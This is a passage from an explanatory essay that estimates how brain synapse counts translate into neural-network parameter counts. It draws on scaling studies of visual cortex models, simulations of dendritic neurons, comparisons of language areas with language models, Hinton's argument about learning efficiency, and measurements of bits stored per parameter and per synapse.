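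C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. Each tenfold increase in C closes about 31 percent of the remaining gap between the neural score and its limit of 0.48. For behaviour, the limit is a perfect score of 1, but each tenfold increase closes only about 13 percent of the gap, so even a score of 0.9 would take something like 10³² operations.

Enlarging the models without adding data raised the average neural score no higher than 0.44. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that 100 times as much computation would be best used to train a model about four times as large on about 25 times as much data. Convolutional structure mattered mainly at the start. ResNets matched the recordings fairly well even before training, while Vision Transformers needed far more data, but all the designs reached similar scores with enough training.

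*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) found the same levelling off in eight collections of recordings from macaques and people. Again, adding parameters stopped helping sooner than adding data did. Training a small Vision Transformer directly on brain responses raised its average score only from 0.529 to 0.535.

These plateaus suggest that the cortex uses its extra synapses for something that a larger image model doesn't do. But both studies used only still images, so they can't show whether training on video would raise the limit. The scores also depend on the mapping from model to brain. In the 2026 study, the standard mapping had 230 million parameters on average, about ten times as many as a small Vision Transformer. Scores kept rising when the researchers used more recordings to fit it.

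*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) used moving scenes instead. Ten people watched over 1,000 three-second clips in a brain scanner, and 47 models processed the same clips. The study covered 19 visual areas, 12 of them in regions that deal largely with motion, space and action. V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video by predicting hidden parts of it, had the highest overall score. But in most areas, very different models did about as well, including CLIP, which learned to match still images with text. By one measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

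Höfling and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which compares each area with all the others. Suppose activity in one person's primary visual cortex has a similarity of 0.9 to the same area in someone else, 0.6 to a later area and 0.3 to a motion area. A model layer that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on the same comparisons matches the first area as well as the human does, but its pattern across the three areas has no correlation with the human one. A layer that scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 has a pattern that correlates perfectly with the human one, even though its scores are lower.

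The patterns were very consistent from person to person, but no model matched them as closely as people matched one another. V-JEPA 2 matched the patterns of most areas poorly. Predicting brain activity well therefore doesn't mean that a model divides up the work of seeing as a brain does. Even this study provides little evidence about the timing of motion, because it reduced the response to each clip to a single average.

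### How much a harder job could explain

We can estimate how many synapses the rest of vision needs by looking at macaques, which perceive motion and depth, move their eyes and reach for objects much as people do. By the earlier rough estimate, their visual cortex has 25 to 85 synapses for each connection in a ResNet-50 of matching resolution without weight sharing. Those extra synapses have to support all the macaque's other visual abilities, unless the brain saves synapses, such as by looping activity through the same circuits. The growth from Stable Diffusion to Wan 2.2 and H3, a factor of 30 to 40, falls in the same range.

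The brain's harder job could therefore plausibly account for one to two of the roughly six orders of magnitude between ResNet-50's parameter count and the human visual cortex's synapse count. Weight sharing accounts for about three and a half. Test scores can't narrow the one-to-two range much, because a model of any size can fail for lack of suitable training or succeed through shortcuts. Brain-alignment scores don't help much either, because models of very different sizes get similar scores.

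The two explanations also reinforce each other, because a brain needs separate synapses at every position for each new kind of filter. Extending the example layer to cover three moments and two eyes adds 184,320 parameters to a model. With the same wiring, a brain would need about 578 million extra synapses.

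## A single cortical neuron imitated by a deep network

Real neurons do more than artificial units, but counting each synapse as one connection assumes that they don't. If a single neuron does the work of a whole network, the visual cortex's 15 to 50 trillion synapses could understate the size of the equivalent artificial network, perhaps by a lot.

### What dendrites can compute

A cortical neuron receives most of its synapses on dendrites, branching fibres that carry signals to the cell body. When the voltage there passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse called a spike along its axon. In the simplest models, all inputs add up in one place, so it doesn't matter which branch they arrive on.

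In a real dendrite, it matters whether active synapses are on the same branch, partly because of NMDA receptors. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex have two main types of receptor, AMPA and NMDA. AMPA receptors open whenever the chemical signal from the other neuron arrives. NMDA receptors pass much more current if the voltage around them is already raised, and they stay open for tens of milliseconds. Synapses that are active together on one branch therefore boost one another, and they can set off a local spike in the branch even if the cell body never reaches its threshold. *Statistical physics of neural systems with non-additive dendritic coupling* (2015) cites estimates of 50 to 100 sites per neuron that can produce such spikes independently.

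Suppose the output of each branch is the square of its number of active synapses. Four active synapses on one branch give 16, but two on each of two branches give only 4 + 4 = 8. A unit that just added its inputs would give 4 in both cases. A neuron with branches like these resembles a small two-layer network, with the branches as the first layer and the cell body as the second.

### Seven layers for one neuron

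In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one neuron. The simulated neuron was a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large type of cortical neuron, from the part of a rat's brain that handles touch. It had 1,278 inputs, half excitatory and half inhibitory, which carried about as many spikes as 10,000 real synapses would. The study is also the first chapter of Beniaguev's 2023 thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*.

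The researchers sent random spikes into the simulated neuron for more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained artificial networks to predict, from the inputs alone, the neuron's voltage and whether it would fire in each millisecond. They scored the spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They considered a network good enough if it reached 0.991.

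| Simulated neuron | Network that imitated it | Input history used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neuron that adds 100 inputs | 1 hidden unit | 80 ms | 0.9973 |
| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 43 ms | 0.9913 |
| Complete layer 5 neuron | 7 hidden layers of 128 units | 153 ms | 0.9911 |

NMDA receptors were therefore the main reason for the network's depth. Removing them also reduces the current entering the neuron, so the researchers increased the input to keep its average firing rate the same. They trained 137 networks, and the complete neuron needed five to eight layers. Without NMDA receptors, the neuron was still harder to imitate than the simple neuron, so other features of the dendrites matter too.

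A single branch was much easier to imitate. The team simulated a branch with nine synapses from a mouse neuron, and a network with four hidden units imitated it well. One of these units responded most strongly when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. A branch can therefore be sensitive to the order of its inputs as well as their number.

The network size required depends on how accurate the imitation has to be. The layer 5 neuron fired about once per second, so only about one millisecond in 1,000 contained a spike. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about as many false spikes as real ones. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that a different threshold would change the exact sizes but not the overall trend.

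The seven layers contain 896 units, so *In the Spotlight*, a page from the Hebrew University brain research centre ELSC, describes a cortical neuron as equivalent to about 600 to 900 artificial ones. The network has far more parameters, around 10 million. The first layer's filters need 1,278 × 128 = 163,584 weights for each millisecond of history they cover. Based on the published dimensions, this layer seems to hold about 8 million weights in total.

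### The same neuron with 8,000 parameters

That is an expensive way to describe how an input's effect fades. The first layer learns separate weights for each millisecond, though a single number for the rate of decay might do. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used this idea to build a much smaller imitation, the ELM neuron. It keeps a short list of memory values, **m**, and updates them at each step. In simplified form, the rule is

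$$\mathbf{m}_t = \lambda\,\mathbf{m}_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,F(\mathbf{s}_t, \mathbf{m}_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

Here **s** is the current input, F is a small network with one hidden layer, Δt is the step length, and τ sets how quickly a memory fades. With τ at 25 milliseconds, a memory keeps about 96 percent of its value after one millisecond and 37 percent after 25. Each memory can have its own τ.

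A second version, Branch-ELM, first sums neighbouring inputs in groups that stand for dendritic branches. All the models in the table reached the 2021 accuracy threshold on the same data.

| Model | Parameters | Per input (1,278) | Per synapse represented (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network of 2021 | about 10 million | 7,800 | 1,000 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | 208 | 27 |
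| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 41 | 5 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

Beniaguev and colleagues called their network's size an upper bound, but thought it might be a fairly tight one. Its parameter count was more than 1,000 times too high. Its seven-layer depth was also partly a result of using a convolutional network, since the ELM neuron uses one small network repeatedly.

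The compact models still support the claim that a neuron is more than a simple unit. An accurate imitation needed 10 to 20 memory values, and accuracy fell significantly without F's hidden layer. Branch-ELM also benefited from neighbouring inputs in the data usually being on the same branch, and it did worse when the researchers removed this pattern.

Its figure of less than one parameter per synapse is too low for a real neuron, because the simulation combines 10,000 synapses into 1,278 inputs. Adding a separate strength for each synapse would bring the total to at most about 18,000 parameters, or 1.8 per synapse.

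### What imitation includes and learning doesn't

A network that imitates a neuron has to reproduce the shape of its dendrites and the behaviour of their receptors, most of which the neuron doesn't learn from experience. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning mainly changes the input layer of the equivalent network, while the deeper weights stay fixed. They mention evidence that branches can also change with experience, so the division isn't exact. But the number of values a neuron learns is probably much closer to its number of synapses than to 10 million.

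If neurons of the same type work in the same way, a computer could store the deeper weights once for all of them. According to the thesis, the brain has only several hundred types of neuron. Even if each type needed its own 10-million-parameter network, 500 types would need 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses. This would be weight sharing between neurons instead of between positions in an image, and it would be an approximation because neurons of one type differ in shape.

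The 2021 network also shares weights across time by sliding the same filters along the input history. Counting each reuse as a separate weight would give a total well above 10 million, but that total isn't relevant here because a brain can reuse its synapses over time.

Teaching a neuron a task is a more direct test of how much it can learn. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, trained a detailed simulation of a layer 5 neuron to sort 100, 1,000 or 2,000 patterns into two groups, changing only the strengths of its synapses. The simulated neuron did about as well as a perceptron, a simple unit that adds its weighted inputs, so its elaborate dendrites did not let it learn many times more than that unit could.

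Dendrites could help more if a neuron also learned which branch to put each synapse on. *Hardware-Amenable Structural Learning for Spike-based Pattern Classification* (2014) gives formulas for the number of different functions a neuron could have if all its synapses were equally strong. A simple neuron with s synapses and d possible inputs has

$$\binom{s+d-1}{s}$$

For a neuron with m branches of k synapses each, the number is

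$$\binom{f+m-1}{m}, \qquad \text{where } f = \binom{k+d-1}{k}$$

A simple neuron with three inputs and four synapses has 15 possible functions. If the synapses are split evenly between two branches, the neuron has 21.

Larger neurons can be compared by the number of bits needed to specify one of their possible functions, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions. A neuron with 10,000 synapses on 100 branches and 10,000 possible inputs needs about 80,000 bits, about four times the 20,000 needed for a simple neuron with the same number of synapses. The ratio is about 10 with 1,000 possible inputs and a little over 2 with 100,000, so branches could multiply a neuron's capacity by between 2 and 10. This is a theoretical limit, because a learning process might never find most of these arrangements of synapses and many of them would be useless.

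A single ELM neuron can do much more if training adjusts all of its weights. One with about 100,000 parameters received images of 128 by 128 pixels, one pixel at a time, and had to decide whether a path connected two dots. It was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But this neuron was over ten times larger than Branch-ELM and learned by backpropagation. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions about what real neurons can learn.

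### Networks with dendrites

If dendrites make each synapse more useful, adding them to artificial networks should reduce the number of parameters needed. Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, tested this on several image datasets. In their dendritic networks, each branch receives 16 pixels and passes its output to only one neuron.

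A dendritic network uses far fewer weights than a fully connected one. To sort 28-by-28-pixel images into ten categories, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units uses 535,040 weights. A dendritic network with 512 branches on 256 neurons uses 11,264, about 2% as many.

The table shows each kind of network's best accuracy across all the sizes tested. In the last column, all the branches of a neuron receive pixels from the same part of the image.

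| Images | Fully connected | Branches with random pixels | Branches with local patches | Patches grouped by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 89.3% | 89.6% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 91.6% | 91.1% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 83.4% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 49.1% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 57.0% |

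The best dendritic network was slightly more accurate than the fully connected one on the first four collections and clearly more accurate on the photographs. Dendritic networks could match the best fully connected network with 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. When the researchers trained the networks on one clothing category at a time, the dendritic networks reached about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 28 percent for the fully connected one.

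But fully connected networks are a weak baseline for images, and on the photographs all the dendritic networks scored far below the 86 percent that Neyshabur's deep locally connected network reached. The dendritic networks' advantage also shrank when Chavlis and Poirazi compared them with randomly wired sparse networks that received the same kinds of input. Much of the saving therefore comes from fewer and more local connections, which convolutional networks already have. This result doesn't justify multiplying the gap between ResNet-50 and the visual cortex by another 10 to 1,000.

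In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) asked how complex each neuron should be when the total number of parameters is fixed. They built networks of ELM neurons and trained them to add spoken digits or predict the next character in Wikipedia text. Neurons of intermediate complexity worked best on both tasks. Quadrupling the parameters of the text network's main layer changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25. Making neurons more complex therefore helps up to a point, but it uses parameters that could go toward more neurons and connections.

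Complicated neurons may also depend less on good wiring. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) gave ELM neurons either neighbouring sound frequencies or randomly selected ones. Neighbouring frequencies led to better recognition of spoken digits, but the advantage disappeared when each neuron had enough memory values. Experiments with simple units may therefore overstate how much a brain gains from local wiring.

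### The 2023 argument for a much larger brain

The 2021 network soon became part of an argument about AI timelines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. They started from an earlier estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, which assumed about 10¹⁵ synapses each passing a signal roughly once per second. They multiplied this by about 1,000 because neurons are more complicated than artificial units, and by about 100 because a neuron also computes when it does not fire.

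The factor of 1,000 seems to come from the number of units in the 2021 network. But the starting estimate counts synapses and assumes almost 12,000 per neuron, so multiplying it by 1,000 implies about 12 million parameters per neuron. That happens to be close to the network's real size of about 10 million, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe the network as having hundreds of thousands of parameters, which would justify a factor of less than 100. They also say the data came from neurons in vitro, when it came from a simulation.

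The compact models are a more serious problem for the argument. Branch-ELM imitates the same neuron to the same standard with 8,104 parameters, fewer than the 12,000 synapses per neuron in the starting estimate, so most of the factor of 1,000 disappears.

The factor of 100 has a better basis, since a neuron's dendrites respond to inputs whether or not it fires. It concerns the speed of computation, however, and has no effect on the number of parameters. We can check the two factors together by calculating what it would take to run an imitation of all 86 billion neurons, updated every millisecond:

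$$86 \times 10^9 \times 10^7 \times 1{,}000 \approx 9 \times 10^{20}\ \text{multiply-adds per second}$$

This agrees with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range. Replacing the 10 million parameters with 8,104 gives about 7 × 10¹⁷, over 1,000 times less. Even that is probably too high, because it assumes the cerebellum's many small neurons are like large cortical ones.

An AI system might not need to reproduce spikes to the millisecond. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that it could need much less computation than a brain, and their forecast allows for this. Other estimates are far lower. The LessWrong post *thoughts on hardware compute requirements for agi* treats 10¹⁴ operations per second as a very conservative upper bound.

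### How much to multiply a synapse count

The right correction for the complexity of neurons depends on which parameters one counts.

| What the count includes | Parameters per synapse |
|---|---|
| Synaptic strengths, with everything else stored once per neuron type | about 1 |
| A compact imitation stored separately for every neuron | 1.5–1.8 |
| Extra capacity from choosing a branch for each synapse | 2–10 |
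| The 2021 network stored separately for every neuron | about 1,000 |

A factor between 1 and 2 seems most likely, and 10 is a reasonable upper limit. The third row is in bits of capacity, so its figures are only roughly comparable with the others. The last row is hard to defend now that much smaller models can do the same task.

These figures come mostly from one type of rat neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that human neurons from layers 2 and 3 are harder for a network of fixed size to imitate than the equivalent rat neurons, because they have larger dendrites and a steeper NMDA response. A compact model of a human neuron might therefore need more than 8,000 parameters. However, Beniaguev cites evidence that about 90 percent of a neuron's excitatory synapses barely affect its voltage at the cell body. If those synapses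 store little, the factor could be below 1.

A factor of 1 to 2 barely changes the earlier estimates for the visual cortex. With a factor of 10, its 15 to 50 trillion synapses would be equivalent to 150 to 500 trillion parameters. The unexplained gap between the visual cortex and a ResNet-50 that processes a million positions without weight sharing would then grow from 190–630 times to 1,900–6,300 times.

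## Language models compared with the human language areas

A correction for complicated neurons would apply to the brain's language areas as much as to its visual areas, so it can't explain why the 2022 estimate showed a large gap in vision and almost none in language. Either language needs a different kind of network, or the estimate compared different things in the two cases.

### The 2022 estimate for language

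The estimate is based on Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, and Wernicke's area, in the left temporal lobe. Nineteenth-century doctors linked these regions to language because patients with damage there had trouble speaking or understanding speech. Together they make up about three of the roughly 50 areas on Brodmann's map of the cortex, or 6 percent. They are estimated to have 400 to 700 million neurons with 1,000 synapses each, for a total of 400 to 700 billion synapses.

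Two of the largest language models of the time, Gopher and PaLM, had 280 billion and 540 billion parameters, so the language areas would have between 0.7 and 2.5 synapses for each parameter in these models. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the models should have been about as good at language as people. The estimate's author thought this was right to within a factor of 10 or so, since the models were better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, such as abstract logic.

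The estimate of 400 to 700 million neurons is too low for 6 percent of the 16 billion cortical neurons, which would be 960 million. The low synapse count matters more. At the anatomical average of about 7,100 synapses per neuron, 400 to 700 million neurons would have 3 to 5 trillion synapses, and 6 percent of the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses is about 10 trillion. With 3 to 10 trillion synapses, the language areas have 6 to 36 synapses per parameter in PaLM or Gopher. That gap is significant, but far smaller than the one between the visual cortex and Stable Diffusion, which is 17,000 to 56,000 synapses per parameter.

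### Where the brain processes language

Modern maps of the brain's language areas don't match Broca's and Wernicke's areas well. In 2022, Lipkin and colleagues combined brain scans from 804 people, most of whom read or heard sentences and, for comparison, strings of meaningless words. The areas that respond more to sentences lie in the left frontal lobe and along much of the left temporal lobe, and their position varies from person to person. Parts of Broca's area also respond to many kinds of difficult tasks that don't involve language. The choice of map could easily double or halve the estimated synapse count.

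Deciding how much of the brain to include in the comparison is harder. The language network handles words and sentences, but people with severe damage to it can often still do arithmetic or play chess. Large language models also do arithmetic, answer exam questions and write programs, which in a person would involve many areas outside the language network. Knowledge of word meanings also seems to be spread widely across the brain. Huth and colleagues (2016) scanned seven people as they listened to hours of stories and found activity related to meaning across much of both hemispheres.

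A third of the neocortex has about 55 trillion synapses, or roughly 100 for each of PaLM's parameters. If this much of the neocortex is the right comparison for a large language model, the original comparison may have matched a small part of the brain with a model that performs the functions of a much larger part.

### Smaller models since 2022

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their flagship models, and the widely repeated figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is unconfirmed. Among open models, whose sizes are known, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. MiniMax-M3 has 428 billion in total. These two models are about as large as Gopher and PaLM or somewhat larger, but far more capable.

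Much smaller models have since matched the large models of 2022 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The last column of the table gives the scores.

| Model | Parameters | Synapses per parameter, 2022 estimate | Synapses per parameter, anatomical counts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 1.4–2.5 | 11–36 | 60.0 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 0.7–1.3 | 6–19 | 69.3 |
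| Qwen3-1.7B (2025) | 1.7 billion | 240–410 | 1,800–5,900 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 100–175 | 750–2,500 | 73.2 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 0.4–0.7 | 3–10 | 87.8 |

Qwen3-1.7B outscores Gopher on this test with less than a hundredth of the parameters. One explanation listed in 2023 was that developers trained language models so inefficiently that much smaller ones could do as well, but the author doubted that a hundredfold reduction was possible. Some of the improvement may come from training on text that resembles the exam questions, and small models still store fewer obscure facts. But the apparent match between language models and the language areas owed a lot to the inefficiency of the 2022 models.

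Another possible explanation was that small models already match people at language itself. In 2022, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next token of a text. This is weak evidence, because people don't normally practise guessing tokens. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a fairer test would be to read a person's predictions directly from brain activity, or to make the model guess by answering questions in words.

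The human language areas have thousands of synapses for every parameter in a small language model that writes fluently. This gap is smaller than the one in vision.

### Rules that repeat and facts that don't

The LessWrong commenter who described convolutional networks as a compressed visual cortex also argued that the gap should be smaller in language. Weight sharing saves the most parameters when the same simple rule holds everywhere in space and time, as the laws of physics do. Language is at the other extreme, because much of what a language model stores is particular facts. A model can't work out from a general rule that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and it has to store the capital of Peru separately.

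Another participant objected that the visual cortex deals with the same repetitive images, so the argument should apply to it too. The commenter agreed but replied that only a computer can take advantage of the repetition.

The argument can be put as a formula. Suppose a task needs R numbers for rules that apply at n places and F numbers for facts that apply at only one. A model with weight sharing stores R + F numbers, but a brain without it needs nR + F synapses. The ratio is

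$$\frac{nR + F}{R + F}$$

If n = 3,000 and the model stores no facts, the brain needs 3,000 times as many synapses as the model has parameters. If facts take up 90 percent of the model's parameters, the ratio falls to about 300, and if they take up 99.9 percent, it falls to 4. Even a small proportion of repeated rules therefore produces a large gap, which should nearly disappear only if the model stores almost nothing but facts.

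This fits the difference between image models and the largest language models, but it doesn't explain the thousands of synapses per parameter in the comparison with Qwen3-1.7B. A language model shares its weights across the positions of a text, and a brain can do the equivalent by reusing its synapses over time. The gap in hearing is hard to explain for the same reason.

A commenter in the same discussion suggested instead that text contains more information than images, and proposed turning every token into a coloured dot, then comparing a billion of those dots with a billion pixels to see which sequence is less predictable. The pixels would probably be less predictable, since good models need roughly 8 to 10 bits to encode each pixel of a small photograph exactly, but only about 3 bits for each token of ordinary web text. However, most of the information in the pixels is fine texture that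 viewers ignore, so this test is a poor measure of how much a model has to learn.

### Hinton's comparison

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, drew a much broader conclusion from similar numbers in a spring 2023 interview. He compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the 500 billion to a trillion in the technology behind ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). Because GPT-4 nevertheless knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, he suggested that it might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain.

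Hinton's numbers varied from one occasion to the next. At a conference that May, he gave the factor as a thousand, according to MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In the best-known version, from the television programme *60 Minutes*, he says that a chatbot knows far more with a trillion connections than a person does with 100 trillion, which suggests that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections" (CBS News, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*).

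Backpropagation is faster than trial and error, as Hinton explains in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post. Trial and error would mean changing a single weight slightly, checking whether the network improved, and keeping the change if it did. With a billion weights, each needing many changes, this would take far too long. Backpropagation works out which direction to change all the weights at once. Hinton had spent years looking for a way the brain could use backpropagation, and by February 2022 was beginning to think that it probably doesn't, according to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022).

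In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that connections in artificial neural networks and in the brain are too different to compare directly. The brain has more than a thousand types of neuron, for example, and it matters which types a synapse connects. Marcus also doubts that chatbots have as much knowledge as Hinton thinks. They had produced the false claim that Elon Musk died in a car crash, and could learn that Tom Cruise is Mary Pfeiffer's son without being able to infer that she is his mother.

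If a synapse does more than a parameter, as Marcus's first objection holds, then the brain has even more machinery for what it knows, which makes Hinton's puzzle harder. The second objection is stronger, because a model that has to learn a fact separately in each direction stores it inefficiently. Hinton's comparison also leaves out knowledge that people don't usually write down, such as how to ride a bicycle, what their friends' voices sound like and where the furniture is in their homes. Many of the brain's 100 trillion synapses must be used for such knowledge, while nearly all of a chatbot's parameters process text.

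A larger problem is that chatbots and people have had very different amounts of experience. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, gives this as the main reason that chatbots know so much. Thousands of copies of a model can each study different data and then average their weight changes, so every copy learns from the data the others saw. People can't exchange synapse strengths, so they have to teach one another slowly. If a model has read thousands of times more than any person, it could know more even with a worse learning algorithm.

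In an interview in The Singju Post, Hinton describes brains and language models as solutions to different problems. A person lives for 2 to 3 billion seconds, so 100 trillion synapses is at least 33,000 for every second of life. A large language model has about 1 percent as many connections and thousands of times more experience. Backpropagation is very good at packing a huge amount of experience into a small number of connections. A brain has plenty of connections but relatively little experience, so it needs to learn as much as possible from each experience. On this view, the low ratio of knowledge to synapses does not show that the brain learns badly.

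### Bits per parameter and per synapse

Researchers have measured how much information a parameter can store. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the facts contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. In 2025, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which a model can only memorise, since they contain no patterns. They found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

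Bartol and colleagues made a related estimate for synapses in 2015. In a piece of rat hippocampus, they found a few pairs of synapses joining the same axon to the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair had experienced the same activity, so any difference in size should show how imprecisely the cell sets a synapse's strength. The paired synapses were nearly identical in size, while synapses in general differed by a factor of up to 60. That range has room for 26 distinguishable sizes, which can hold about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Samavat and colleagues improved the method in 2024 and found 24 sizes, which can hold between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

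These similar figures measure different things. The synapse figure is the precision of a single storage site. The corresponding figure for a parameter is the 16 or 32 bits a computer uses to represent it. Morris and colleagues measured how much a whole network could reproduce, and doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the result only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained models to 8 bits, the models lost almost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits left only about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. A brain might therefore be able to recall less than one bit per synapse, although a network that learned with coarse weights from the start could do better than one rounded afterwards.

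The synapse figure may also be too low because it leaves out the wiring. A language model's connections follow a plan that takes very little information to describe. In a brain, experience partly determines which neurons connect, so information can be stored in the pattern of connections as well as in their strengths.

Neither figure measures how much knowledge a network stores. In 1986, Landauer used experiments on memory for text and pictures to estimate that a person accumulates about a billion bits over a lifetime. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that knowing a language takes about 1.5 megabytes, or 12 million bits, nearly all of it for word meanings.

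| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Capacity of the neocortex, at 4.1–4.7 bits per synapse | 670–770 trillion |
| Capacity of the language areas, at 4.1–4.7 bits per synapse | 12–47 trillion |
| Capacity of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bits per parameter | 2 trillion |
| What a person remembers | about 1 billion |
| What a person knows about a language | about 12 million |

By these estimates, people remember about one bit for every 164,000 synapses in the neocortex. Even if Landauer's figure were 1,000 times too low because it omits skills and perception, storage space would not limit human knowledge. A trillion-parameter model could hold 2,000 times Landauer's figure for a person, which agrees with Hinton's "thousands of times", but it would need enough training text to fill that space.

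At 2 bits per parameter, 12 million bits would fit in a model with 6 million parameters. In 2023, Eldan and Li trained models with under 10 million parameters that could write coherent stories using a small child's vocabulary. The language areas have far more synapses than they need to store a language, but they may need many of them to learn it.

### Learning from little text

A person who read 250 words a minute without pause for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words, or 14 billion tokens. Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 2,600 times as many. Real people take in far fewer words, and a child typically hears under 100 million by the age of 13.

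The 2022 estimate includes two ways a brain could make up for a lack of data. It might use a huge number of synapses, or it might learn more efficiently from each example. The author preferred the second explanation, partly because people can seek out the experiences they need, while a model is trained on whatever text it is given. The author also argued that monkeys and people see and hear similar amounts, yet evolution kept enlarging the sensory areas, which would have been a waste if extra synapses were of little use without extra data. But this argument also fits the first explanation, since it implies that a bigger network can learn more from the same experience.

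Hinton had tested a simple version of the first explanation. In the AIhub interview, he estimates that a person moves the eyes to a new point about 10 billion times in a lifetime. If each of these fixations is one training example, a brain with 100 trillion synapses has 10,000 per example. For the standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, the same ratio would require a network with about half a billion parameters. Such a network worked, although traditional statistics suggests that it should memorise the digits and fail on new ones. Hinton attributes its success to getting every training example right so quickly that it stops learning before it picks up misleading details.

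How much can size make up for missing text? Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for a language model's prediction error in 2022, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

They found that training uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. For 14 billion tokens, that would be a model with 700 million parameters, and its error would be about 2.68. Making the model larger shrinks the middle term but not the last one, so even an infinitely large model would have an error of 2.28. By this formula, a model with about 4 billion parameters could reach the same error with 80 billion tokens, about six times as much text. A corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024 puts the figure at about seven times.

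The formula assumes that a model reads its text only once. In 2025, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied repeated reading of 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing power. With the usual training method, larger models and more passes eventually made the results worse because the models overfitted. The researchers prevented this by using about 30 times the usual weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero. Larger models were then always better, up to 1.4 billion parameters, or seven per token. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved the results further. In the limit of unlimited computing power, the combined method needed about a fifth as much text as the usual one.

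An open contest run by the company Q Labs in 2026 went further with 100 million tokens. The winning group of ten models, with 1.8 billion parameters each, did as well as an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model would have about 50 million parameters, so learning the same amount from a tenth of the text may have taken a hundred times as many parameters or more. The winning group had 180 parameters per token. The language areas, with 3 to 10 trillion synapses, would have 200 to 700 synapses per token for someone who never stopped reading, and many more for a real person.

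Scarce data therefore plausibly explains much of the gap in language. But a tenfold saving is small compared with a factor of 2,600, so people must have other ways to make do with so little text. They also learn what words mean by seeing and handling things, and other people correct them. Inherited wiring may help too. On a 2023 panel transcribed by CBMM (2023), Hinton argued that earlier comparisons had set university students against networks that started with no knowledge. Large language models that have already read a lot can learn a new task from a few examples almost as efficiently as a student, so much of the human advantage may come from what people already know.

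A network that had to be large to learn may not need to stay large. Kim and colleagues trained a single model to imitate a group of models, and it kept 83 percent of the group's advantage with an eighth of the parameters. A brain has no obvious way to move what it has learned into a smaller network, so an adult keeps most of the synapses that made learning possible. A model might therefore match the language areas with a few billion parameters if it can learn from the whole internet or from a larger model, but might need trillions if it has to learn from only what one person reads and hears.

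## Forecasts that convert brain size into model size

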